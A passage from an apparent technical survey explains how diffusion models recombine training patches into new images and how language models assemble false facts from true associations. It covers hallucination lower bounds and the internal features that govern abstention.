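The shirt looks like a confabulation that combines two kinds of garment, but the duplicate test does not show which training images produced it. Pham and colleagues caution that spurious states need not be mixtures of stored patterns. They define a spurious state only by its basin of attraction and leave open how the network constructs it.

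The three types also do not show whether an image is correct. The duplicate test classes a flawless new shirt as spurious if the model draws it twice, and a six-fingered hand as generalised if the model draws it only once. The test measures how the model arrives at an image, so checking the image's validity requires a separate test.

The number of samples also affects the classification. Suppose a model reaches a particular spurious state once in every 100,000 attempts on average. If the training set has 7,310 images and the model generates four times that many samples, a sample from this state has about a 25% chance of having a duplicate. With eight times as many samples, the chance is about 44%. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports the same effect for the small photographs. Doubling the number of samples revealed more spurious samples near the peak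 but left the overall trend unchanged. Larger networks could memorise more images, so the transition occurred at larger training sets.

Energy does not reliably identify spurious samples. In a lightly loaded Hopfield network, a blend of three memories has a higher energy than the memories, but in the models of small photographs, spurious samples had a lower average energy than memorised or generalised samples during the transition. The curvature of the energy often separated memorised from generalised samples, but did not consistently separate all three types.

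Pham and colleagues describe spurious samples as the first signs of generalisation. Their appearing first does not show that spurious states cause generalisation, because adding training data could produce both independently. A causal test would have to suppress the spurious states and check whether the model still learned to generalise.

The evidence for large models is weaker still. Pham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion produced pictures that resembled a training image but differed in details such as the pattern of a rug. The model produced similar versions of these pictures from different starting noise. The researchers selected the examples by hand, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such states are.

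### Images assembled from patches

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains in detail how these models produce new combinations. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so each output pixel can depend only on the patch of input around it, and the network must treat a patch in much the same way wherever it occurs.

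Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best that a model can do under these limits, which stop it from learning the exact score and merely copying its training images. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, the predicted clean value of pixel *p* is

$$\hat x_t(p)=\sum_{\varphi}w_\varphi\,\varphi_0,\qquad w_\varphi\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_{\Omega_p}-\varphi\rVert^2}{2t}\right)$$

The sum runs over every patch $\varphi$ in the training images, $\varphi_0$ is the centre pixel of that patch, and $x_{\Omega_p}$ is the patch around *p* in the noisy image. The weights add up to 1. As the noise falls, the closest training patch receives nearly all the weight. Different parts of the image can converge to patches from different training images, so the result is a mosaic in which every small area resembles part of a training image.

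Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. With patches of three by three pixels, a finished image is stable if every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because a pixel at the edge of a stripe matches six of the nine pixels in its patch. The columns of an image 32 pixels wide form 16 pairs, and colouring each pair black or white gives 65,536 stable images, only two of which are training images.

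The theory also explains wrong numbers of limbs. Kamb and Ganguli found that the area the trained networks used at each stage of generation was large at first and shrank to less than about five pixels across near the end. At that stage, one part of a clothing image can turn into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are forming elsewhere. The networks drew trousers with three legs and tops with three arms, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise.

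This is strong evidence for the mechanism in convolutional networks. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the patch size at each stage to the networks, yet the formula predicted individual images closely, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.9 or higher (1 would be a perfect prediction) on four kinds of image. Patch assembly might also explain the pictures with two squares that Aithal and colleagues attributed to mode interpolation. Each square is correct on its own, and the rule against having two applies to the whole picture.

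Many image generators also have attention layers, which let distant parts of the image influence each other. For one such model, the mosaic theory's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a theory of pure memorisation. The model often produced a more coherent object where the theory predicted a mosaic. Attention therefore seems to supply some of the missing constraints, but there is no equally precise account of how.

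### How many examples a model needs

Researchers use artificial languages whose rules they know completely to measure how much data it takes to learn which combinations are valid. In one of these, the Random Hierarchy Model, each symbol can expand into several pairs of lower-level symbols. For example, A might become *ab* or *cd*, and B might become *ac* or *bd*. If a rule one level up allows AB but not BA, then *abac* is valid and *acab* is not, although both consist of valid pairs.

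*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses a version with four levels, six symbols per level and four expansions per symbol. It has about 6.44 billion valid strings of 16 symbols, or 0.23% of all possible strings of that length. A diffusion model trained on 20,000 of them, about three in a million, can generalise to new valid strings.

So few examples are enough because the model does not have to learn each string separately. Different expansions of the same symbol, such as *ab* and *cd*, occur in the same contexts. A network can use this to group them and then look for rules between the groups. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, calculated how much data this takes. Let *v* be the number of symbols per level, *m* the number of expansions of each symbol and *P*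 the number of training strings. From the second level up, the correlation that reveals the rules at level $\ell$ has a typical size of $(v^3m^{\ell+2})^{-1/2}$, and the random error in measuring it is about $(v^2mP)^{-1/2}$. The two are equal when

$$P=v\,m^{\ell+1}$$

For the language with 6.44 billion strings, the formula gives 384 examples for the second level, 1,536 for the third and 6,144 for the fourth. It omits a constant factor, so the fourfold increase at each level matters more than the exact numbers.

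A model with too little data therefore learns which neighbouring symbols belong together before it learns how larger parts combine. In this language, a third of all pairs at each level are invalid. If a model learned only the lowest level and combined the resulting pairs at random, 6% of its strings would obey all the higher rules. The other 94% would consist of valid pairs but break at least one higher rule, like the trousers with three legs.

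Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on such languages. The models learned the levels in this order, and the amount of data they needed grew as predicted. After about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text, a model combined words correctly over short stretches but did not write coherent sentences. After ten billion, the coherent stretches were longer. A model trained on photographs first produced textures, then parts of objects and finally whole scenes. The text and photograph results agree with the theory but cannot confirm its formula, because nobody knows the full rules of natural text or photographs.

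Training time has a similar effect. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) states that the number of training steps needed to learn a level is proportional to the number of examples needed. Stopping early can therefore leave the higher rules unlearned, even when the training set is large enough. But a large network that trains for too long can start to memorise its examples, much as an associative memory preserves the errors in its examples after too much unlearning. Favero and colleagues stopped training when the loss on held-out data levelled off or started to rise.

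### Rules about exact quantities

Rules that involve measurements appear harder to learn than rules about symbols. Han, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, trained a model on 4,000 simple pictures of a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. Every picture followed a coarse rule, that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, and an exact one,

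$$l_1h_2=l_2h_1$$

Here $l_1$ is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, $h_1$ is the sun's height above the top of the pole, $h_2$ is the height of the pole and $l_2$ is the length of the shadow. If the pole is 2 units high and the sun is 6 units to the side and 3 units above the top of the pole, the shadow must be 4 units long. A shadow of 5 units is wrong in this picture, although it would be right for a slightly lower sun.

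Of 2,000 generated pictures, 30% lacked an essential part or were otherwise unusable. All but one of the remaining pictures followed the coarse rule, but their shadows did not follow the exact rule. The same pattern appeared in three other tasks and in tests with larger training sets, higher resolution and other types of network. Han and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise pictures that followed the exact rule and used it to guide generation. This helped only a little, because the classifier could not easily distinguish correct shadows from slightly wrong ones.

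They prove that in a simplified setting, the error a diffusion model with a two-layer network makes in such a rule cannot fall below a constant. The proof does not cover deeper networks, so it doesn't contradict the success of Favero and colleagues with deep networks and discrete symbols. The length of a shadow can also be wrong by any amount, unlike a string of symbols, which either obeys a rule or breaks it. The training loss penalises a small error in length only slightly, even though the error makes the picture physically impossible.

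### Rare combinations and forbidden ones

In all these examples, the parts alone do not determine whether a combination is valid. The correct length of a shadow depends on the sun and the pole, and a pair of symbols can be right or wrong depending on a rule several levels up. The rule can even lie outside the data. The string "weg" is not a word in English, but in German it means "away", and its letters do not determine which language applies.

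Training data can reveal some of these constraints. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 shirts, half of them with two sleeves and half with none. If left and right sleeves occurred independently, about 500 shirts would have exactly one sleeve. The absence of such shirts is overwhelming evidence that sleeves normally come in pairs. A model can learn this if it processes both sides of the shirt together, but not if it processes only small patches, however many shirts it is trained on.

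The same data cannot show that a one-sleeved shirt is impossible. If 1 in 10,000 real shirts had a single sleeve by design, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 90% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 only rules out, with 95% confidence, a frequency above about 0.3%. The data therefore leave open whether a model that draws a one-sleeved shirt is inventing it or a model that never draws one is omitting a real garment. More photographs would narrow the range of possible frequencies, but confirming that a particular design exists requires other evidence, such as a maker's catalogue.

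Training on even a million more handwritten digits would not teach a network which of the invented symbols are letters, because that depends on an alphabet that people have agreed on.

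## How language models assemble false facts from true parts

General knowledge about chemists, Hungary and the nineteenth century can suggest likely birthplaces for a particular Hungarian chemist, but it can't determine the actual town. A language model that lacks the fact, or fails to retrieve it, can still produce a specific town from what it has learned about similar people.

### From a name to a word

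A transformer keeps one residual stream for each token, and every layer adds to it. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small feedforward network then processes each token separately.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) reports that a model's lower layers first add attributes of the subject to the stream at the end of its name, mainly through their feedforward networks. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", these attributes can include both Rome and Italy, because the request for a country comes after the name and a token receives information only from earlier tokens. Attention heads then carry attributes to the last token, "of", where the output layer converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. In models based on Qwen, however, early attention layers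 contribute more than feedforward networks at the end of the subject's name, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025).

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each component adds to each word's score, mainly in Pythia-2.8B, an open model. Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of its attributes regardless of the question. One such head raises the score of "basketball" even when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Other heads attend to the words "in the country of" and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Some heads do both, and the feedforward networks also raise the scores of answers of the requested type. Most of these components could not produce the correct answer alone. When the question is which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy"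 scores highest because components raise its score both as an attribute of the Colosseum and as a country.

The model adds these scores, as did the readout that could not separate "wig" from "weg", so a wrong word can come out highest if it scores well enough from both sources. Sydney, for example, is strongly associated with Australia and is the right type of answer to a question about its capital. But Chughtai and colleagues studied only prompts for which the correct answer had one of the ten highest scores. Their results explain successful recall, and applying them to false answers is an inference.

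### A birthplace for an invented chemist

Suppose someone asks for the birth city of Elek Tarvasi, a nineteenth-century chemist invented for this example. No training text describes him, but his name resembles Hungarian names, and the question gives his profession and century. The table shows how these features could add up. The scores are made up, and the last column converts each total $z$ into a probability proportional to $e^z$.

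| Answer | Request for a city | Hungarian name | Nineteenth-century chemist | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 59% |
| Vienna | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 22% |
| London | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8% |
| Szeged | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Hungary | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3% |

Each contribution reflects something true about cities, Hungarians or chemists, but the answer "Budapest" is false. If the model always outputs the most probable word, it states this answer flatly, without giving its 59% probability. A separate mechanism that detects whether a name is familiar may make the model decline to answer, but it does not supply a birthplace.

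The same general features could also describe a real chemist who was born in Szeged. If the model has stored an association between his name and Szeged that adds 4 to Szeged's score, the probability of Szeged rises to 83%. If the association adds only 1, Budapest is still more likely, at 52% to Szeged's 19%, and the model gives a false answer even though it has stored the true one.

Training strengthens such associations by reducing the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct word. When the training text says that the chemist came from Szeged, gradient descent pushes the score of Szeged up with a strength of 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 and the score of Budapest down with a strength of 0.59. As with the apes and onions, part of the change goes into weights that similar names share, which over many examples come to reflect how common each birthplace is. The model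 can store the exception that this chemist came from Szeged only in weights specific to his name, and it has no such weights for an invented name.

Frequency and recombination together explain this example. The frequency of each birthplace determines the size of its contribution, and the shared features determine which people the contributions apply to. The result becomes a full blend when the model adds a university, a teacher and a prize, each typical of someone similar, and the biography as a whole matches nobody.

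Each detail a model writes also becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested the effect of this on later errors, using 111 answers in which three models had stated a wrong fact and built on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact reduced later errors about as much, and when the researchers asked the question separately, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases.

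So in most of these cases the models were not suppressing a fact they could otherwise state. The later claims may have depended on the particular wrong fact, or some may have been separate inventions that a new continuation happened to leave out. Either way, the experiment shows that an early detail can influence later ones, but not where the first false detail came from.

### When a frequent association hides a rarer one

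A model can also give a false answer even when a word in the question rules it out. When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, one model answered "Kim Jong Un," who is a politician. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses a rarer one that shares part of its wording. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had described the resulting errors as amalgamations.

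One of their examples pairs "Happy New Year" with "Happy Groundhog Day". The two phrases share the word "Happy", and the error would be "Happy Groundhog Year", which combines the rarer beginning with the more frequent ending. Zhang and colleagues measured such errors with

$$R=\frac{p(\text{frequent ending}\mid\text{rare beginning})}{p(\text{frequent ending}\mid\text{frequent beginning})}$$

If the model always distinguishes the beginnings, *R* is 0. If "New" and "Groundhog" make no difference to its prediction, *R* is 1.

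In models trained from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, with one factor varied at a time, *R* rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of three quantities: how many times more frequent the dominant association was (from 2 to 100 times), how long the whole beginning was compared with its distinguishing part, and how large the model was. Trends fitted to these models predicted, with an average relative error of 8%, the error rates of models fine-tuned on natural-language tasks. The logarithmic rise cannot continue indefinitely, since *R* reaches its maximum once the distinguishing words have lost all effect.

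Zhang and colleagues controlled the training data, so this is good evidence that unequal frequency causes errors even when every training statement is true. The evidence for recombination is weaker because, although the false statement by definition joins the beginning of one training item to the ending of another, the model could produce it by ignoring the word "Groundhog" and completing "Happy" in the most common way. Zhang and colleagues left the study of the model's internal representations to future work.

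Their correction shows that the ignored word can still have some influence. They remove it from the question *X* to get a shortened question *X′*, and then choose the answer *y* with the highest value of

$$\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

among the plausible candidates. Suppose that removing "singer" raises the probability of Kim Jong Un from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers that of an actual singer from 0.1 to 0.01. The scores are then about −0.2 and 2.3, so the singer wins. On one test of conflicting knowledge, this method raised the accuracy of a Llama 2 model from 8.5% to 26.8%. It can recover an answer only if the distinguishing word still affects the probabilities, and most answers on that test remained wrong.

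Popularity alone is a less convincing explanation. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40% to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. We can't tell whether this reflects a preference for popular names without knowing how often a plausible wrong answer would be more popular by chance.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists fairly well, then added a fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. A simple preference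 for the more famous scientist therefore does not explain the errors.

Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with less and more reasoning before the answer, and found that they chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of questions. The researchers also asked about the two decisive facts separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning got both facts right in 76% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the facts when given them, but did not always retrieve and apply them.

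Hu and colleagues explain this by competition between associations. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ are the training frequencies of the tempting association and the correct one, their model gives approximately

$$\frac{P(\text{tempting answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})}\gtrsim\frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*}$$

The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The paper suggests that the frequency of a particular link, such as the one between Einstein and relativity, matters, and not the person's fame. It does not measure these frequencies and describes its evidence as behavioural. A wrong choice attaches a description to the wrong person, as in a binding error, but the question had already placed both names beside the description. The test is therefore better evidence of failed use of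 stored facts than of spontaneous recombination.

The same failure occurs in everyday choices. Many models recommend walking to a car wash when it is only 50 metres away, although the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, the four models each made between 18 and 182 errors. Missing facts cannot explain these mistakes, because the decisive information was in the question.

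Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried on a larger scale to separate facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having stored a fact if it could supply it in at least one of two tasks that included the passage preceding the fact. It counted as knowing the fact only if it passed all four questions asked without that passage, two in each direction. One direction asks where Oasis played their first gig, for instance, and the other asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass a task or question, the model had to get more than half of its gradable answers right.

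By this test, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third without reasoning first. With reasoning, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that these models had stored but not recalled, and a much smaller share of those they had not stored.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but all four questions to count as knowing it. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task and question, it would appear to have stored 99% of facts but know only 66%. This example exaggerates the effect, since real results for the same fact are unlikely to be independent. Comparing directions avoids the problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, while none of the 13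 models did clearly worse on reversed questions in a multiple-choice format. This is evidence that failed access causes some errors, but Calderon and colleagues did not analyse whether the false answers combined details from other facts.

Kim and colleagues use a re-elicitation test for a similar purpose, to distinguish confabulations from semantic illusions. The test's labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Correction methods worked much better on errors that at least one rewording had fixed.

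A model can appear to have lost knowledge when only the format or length of its answers has changed. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before further training but not afterwards, as scored by exact match. For 77.3% of them, the new answer had the wrong format or too many words. Adding four examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers.

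### Replacing attention with a state-space model

Attention carries facts to the end of a question, so it might be a source of false combinations. Sadi and colleagues tested its role by comparing Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba replaces attention with a state-space model, which updates a fixed-size summary as it moves through the text.

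Replacing attention did not change how often the models failed to recall facts without help. The largest model of each type, with 2.8 billion parameters, answered 3 of 200 difficult questions correctly. With scores this low, neither model could do much worse than the other, so attention could still have a smaller role in recall.

The models did differ when the researchers placed a false statement in the prompt. They took 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, and put a false version of each at the beginning, middle or end of a short or longer text, which made 666 tests. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood in 650 tests and the largest Mamba model in 566. In 90 tests only Pythia repeated it, and in 6 only Mamba did. The difference was much larger between the models with 1.4 billion parameters, where Pythia repeated the falsehood in 648 tests and Mamba in 186.

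Knowing more facts does not fully explain why Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods. When the longer texts contradicted facts that the largest Pythia and Mamba models had both answered correctly without any text, Pythia repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods and Mamba repeated 210. The large Mamba model could also read the inserted statements, since it used them to answer 7 of 8 questions that it could not answer otherwise. But this is a small sample, and Mamba may read less reliably when the text contradicts a stored fact. The two types of model also differ in ways other than attention.

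Two worked examples before each text instructed the models to answer only from what they had read, so repeating the false statement followed the instructions even though the answer was false. This experiment shows how strongly each type of model follows its context, but it does not show recombination, because the prompt already contained the complete false answer.

### Features in noise and features that predict errors

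Evidence about features has to come from inside the network. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) gave a CLIP image encoder 1.3 million images of random noise. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting activity at each layer, then looked for the real photographs that most strongly activated each of the autoencoder's directions. Many directions each responded to photographs of one kind of thing, although the autoencoder had been trained only on activity from noise.

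For some of these directions, adding a large amount of the direction to the model's activity for 32 unrelated images changed all 32 labels to the direction's own category. The directions can therefore affect the model's output, but this doesn't show that noise alone makes the model produce those categories, because the researchers chose the strength of the added signal.

In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues scrambled images and text and described the model's activity with autoencoders trained on ordinary inputs. The more they scrambled the input, the more features became active, especially in the middle layers. They interpret this as the model imposing familiar concepts on unclear input. Alternatively, the autoencoder may need more features to describe activity unlike anything in its training.

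They also report that the features active in Gemma 2B-IT, a small language model, while it read a text could predict how unfaithful its summary would be. This makes the features useful for predicting errors, but they may not cause them, since a difficult text could both activate more features and lead to a worse summary.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, link features to individual wrong answers more directly. They worked with Gemma-2-9B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. For each feature *i*, they calculated

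$$C_i=s_i\,\mathbf d_i\cdot(\mathbf u_{\text{wrong}}-\mathbf u_{\text{correct}})$$

where $s_i$ is its strength, $\mathbf d_i$ its direction, and $\mathbf u$ the direction that the output layer uses to score a word. If a feature has strength 2 and each unit adds 0.8 to the wrong word's score and 0.3 to the correct word's, $C_i$ is 1. They selected the 100 features with the largest values and trained a simple classifier on them to detect a range of errors, including wrong numbers and the substitution of one name for another.

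Chen and colleagues describe these features as causing the errors. The formula identifies features that directly favour the wrong word, but it leaves out their effects through later layers and does not explain why they were active. When the model wrongly answers "Budapest", a feature for "Hungarian" could receive a high value, but so could a feature that represents only the word "Budapest" after earlier layers have selected it. The paper's "potential energy" is only a distance from the average activity for factual answers, and the network does not lower it the way an associative memory lowers its energy.

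Errors made of plausible parts may be hard to detect from the output. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) argues that sentence embeddings cannot separate "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, since both answers fit the question's vocabulary and form. On the questions about scientists, Hu and colleagues found that detectors using only a model's activity or uncertainty scored between 0.53 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A detector that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99.

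### Changing the features behind a false answer

To show that shared features cause a false answer, researchers would have to change those features and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For the invented chemist, they could replace the feature for a Hungarian name with one for a Portuguese name without changing the question. They could also change the birthplace of one similar, real chemist in the training data and retrain the model. The table gives the expected results for three possible sources of the answer "Budapest".

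| Source of the false answer | Replace the Hungarian feature | Change one similar chemist's birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest is a common answer for any name | No change | No change |
| Many people with Hungarian names came from Budapest | Answer moves to a Portuguese city | Almost no change |
| The model borrows from one similar chemist | Answer may change | Answer changes to the new birthplace |

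The replacement should leave unrelated answers, such as the chemist's profession, unchanged. Because features in superposition overlap, the researchers would also have to show that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect. They would need to repeat the test on many false answers, since a single successful replacement might be a coincidence.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activity of attention heads, but for facts the model recalled correctly. Suresh and colleagues changed image labels by adding features. Zhang and colleagues changed how often associations appeared in training, but did not trace which features carried them. Miller and colleagues replaced "Mike" with "aqua", which shows that such a change can be quite precise, but the original answer was not false. None of these experiments replaced a shared feature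 behind a false fact and compared the result with the predictions of the other explanations.

Researchers could run a cleaner test by training a small model on invented biographies in which every birthplace is equally common. They could then vary only how many features two people share, and count how often the model gives one person's birthplace to the other. If these errors increased with the number of shared features and decreased when researchers removed those features from the model's activity, differences in how common the birthplaces are could not explain them.

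## Training language models to withhold invented answers

Training can stop a language model from inventing a chemist's birthplace by supplying the right town or by teaching abstention, which means declining to answer when the model doesn't know. If no training text gives the birthplace, only abstention can help.

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, it learns to act as an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers and through reinforcement learning. False answers begin in pretraining, and developers mostly try to suppress them in post-training.

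### What next-word training can rule out

The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the training text. It has no term for false statements that never occur in that text. Training lowers their probability only indirectly, because all probabilities must add up to 1 and raising the probability of the training text leaves less for other text.

Training lowers the probability of a false combination more when the data distinguish it from true ones. The day 31 and the month February are both common in birthdays, but nobody is born on 31 February. Every person's birthday in the training text is evidence against this date, so the model soon gives it almost no probability after any name.

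For the invented chemist Elek Tarvasi, by contrast, nothing in the data favours 4 March over 5 March as his birthday. If all dates are equally common, the model minimises its expected loss by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, for a loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9. A model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 99% and spread the rest evenly over the dates would have a loss of about 10.5 whenever the text stated a date. Next-word training therefore favours abstention only to the extent that the training text contains it, and biographers who don't know a birthday usually leave it out.

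### A floor under the error rate

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a general lower bound by comparing two tasks, generating statements and judging whether a given statement is valid. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible false ones. In the judging task, half the statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are drawn evenly from *E*. A base model can do this task if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$ and rejects the rest. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the statements, the probability that it generates a false one is

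$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here the miscalibration $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their frequency in the training distribution.

To prove the bound, suppose the model accepts a share $f$ of the false statements and rejects a share $r$ of the valid ones, so that $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}=f+r$. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates these with a total probability of at least $f$. The statements it rejects have a total probability of at least $r-\delta$ under the model. Each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so the valid ones among them total at most $|V|/|E|$ and the false ones total at least $r-\delta-|V|/|E|$. Adding the probabilities of the accepted and rejected false statements gives the bound.

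When the statements are answers to questions, the bound uses the number of valid and false answers per question. A question about Tarvasi's birthday, if he were real, would have two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. If a base model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, it rejects every date. It misclassifies half the statements, and $\delta$ is zero. The bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

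### Why facts that appear once matter

How often a model is asked such questions depends on how many people are missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question occurs only once. If ten statements about birthdays include five about Einstein, three about Curie and one each about two other people, the singleton rate is 20%.

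The number of people who appear only once in the training set indicates how many never appear at all. If one more statement is drawn, the chance that it is about somebody new is the chance that its subject occurs only once in the enlarged set. Because the order of the draws does not matter, this equals the expected share of statements in that set whose subject occurs only once. *Innovation*, a 2026 theory paper, calls the probability of unseen facts the missing mass and describes the hallucination rate of a calibrated model as approximately equal to it. The model could memorise every birthday it saw once and still have this error rate, because the errors concern people it never saw.

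For *N* training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where sr is the singleton rate and $|E|$ is the smallest number of false answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 false dates per person and no miscalibration, a billion examples give a floor of 18.9%. Ten million give 15.3%, and with ten thousand the correction is so large that the bound is useless. They also prove that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20% in the case with a billion examples, so the floor there is nearly exact.

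The theorem assumes that each answer is random and independent of the others, with every possible answer equally likely. This fits birthdays but not birthplaces, since a model that guesses Budapest for Hungarian chemists will often be right. The theorem also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text is true, and that people come up in users' questions as often as they do in the text. Relaxing these last three assumptions would generally make errors more frequent.

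The remaining condition is calibration. If $\delta$ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted statements by one constant and rescaling the total to 1 would lower the loss. A model flexible enough to make this change should therefore end pretraining with a small $\delta$. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

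A model can avoid the lower bound on errors by abstaining, but it is then no longer calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" about Tarvasi makes no errors, but it gives a probability of 1 to a response that never appears in the training text, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of questions and answers with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, while accepting that no model can answer every question correctly.

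The floor applies to false answers however the model produces them. One example from Kalai and colleagues involves recombined text. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it must continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way. If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and the two beginnings are equally common, any trigram model joins the wrong halves at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that can use the first word avoids the error. Models can also give false answers without missing any facts. Hu and colleagues found models choosing the wrong scientist even when they could state both decisive facts separately.

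### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain on the right questions, a model needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open language models, in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other.

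The best features worked for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on names the model knew, such as the film *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on "20 Angry Men" and on "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song. Both are made-up titles that combine familiar words, so in these cases the model had a signal that distinguished a blend from the real item.

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. They strengthened a feature by adding a signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question. When they changed the weights so that no part of the network could write to this feature, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced abstention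 only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also controlled whether the chat-tuned version declined to answer. Pretraining therefore produces a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to connect that signal to declining to answer. The same features also affect recall. Certain attention heads carry facts from a name to the end of the question. They attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the unknown-name feature makes them attend less even to famous names.

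Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, declines to answer by default because a group of features for being unable to answer becomes active whenever a user asks a question. Features for known names and known answers suppress this group, which lets the model reply. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise. When researchers activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

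This mechanism can fail when the model has learned a name but not the particular fact requested. When asked for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition. The answer was plausible because the paper is in Karpathy's field, but he did not write it. Some of the features for known names and answers were weakly active and partly suppressed the features for declining. Inhibiting the known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline instead.

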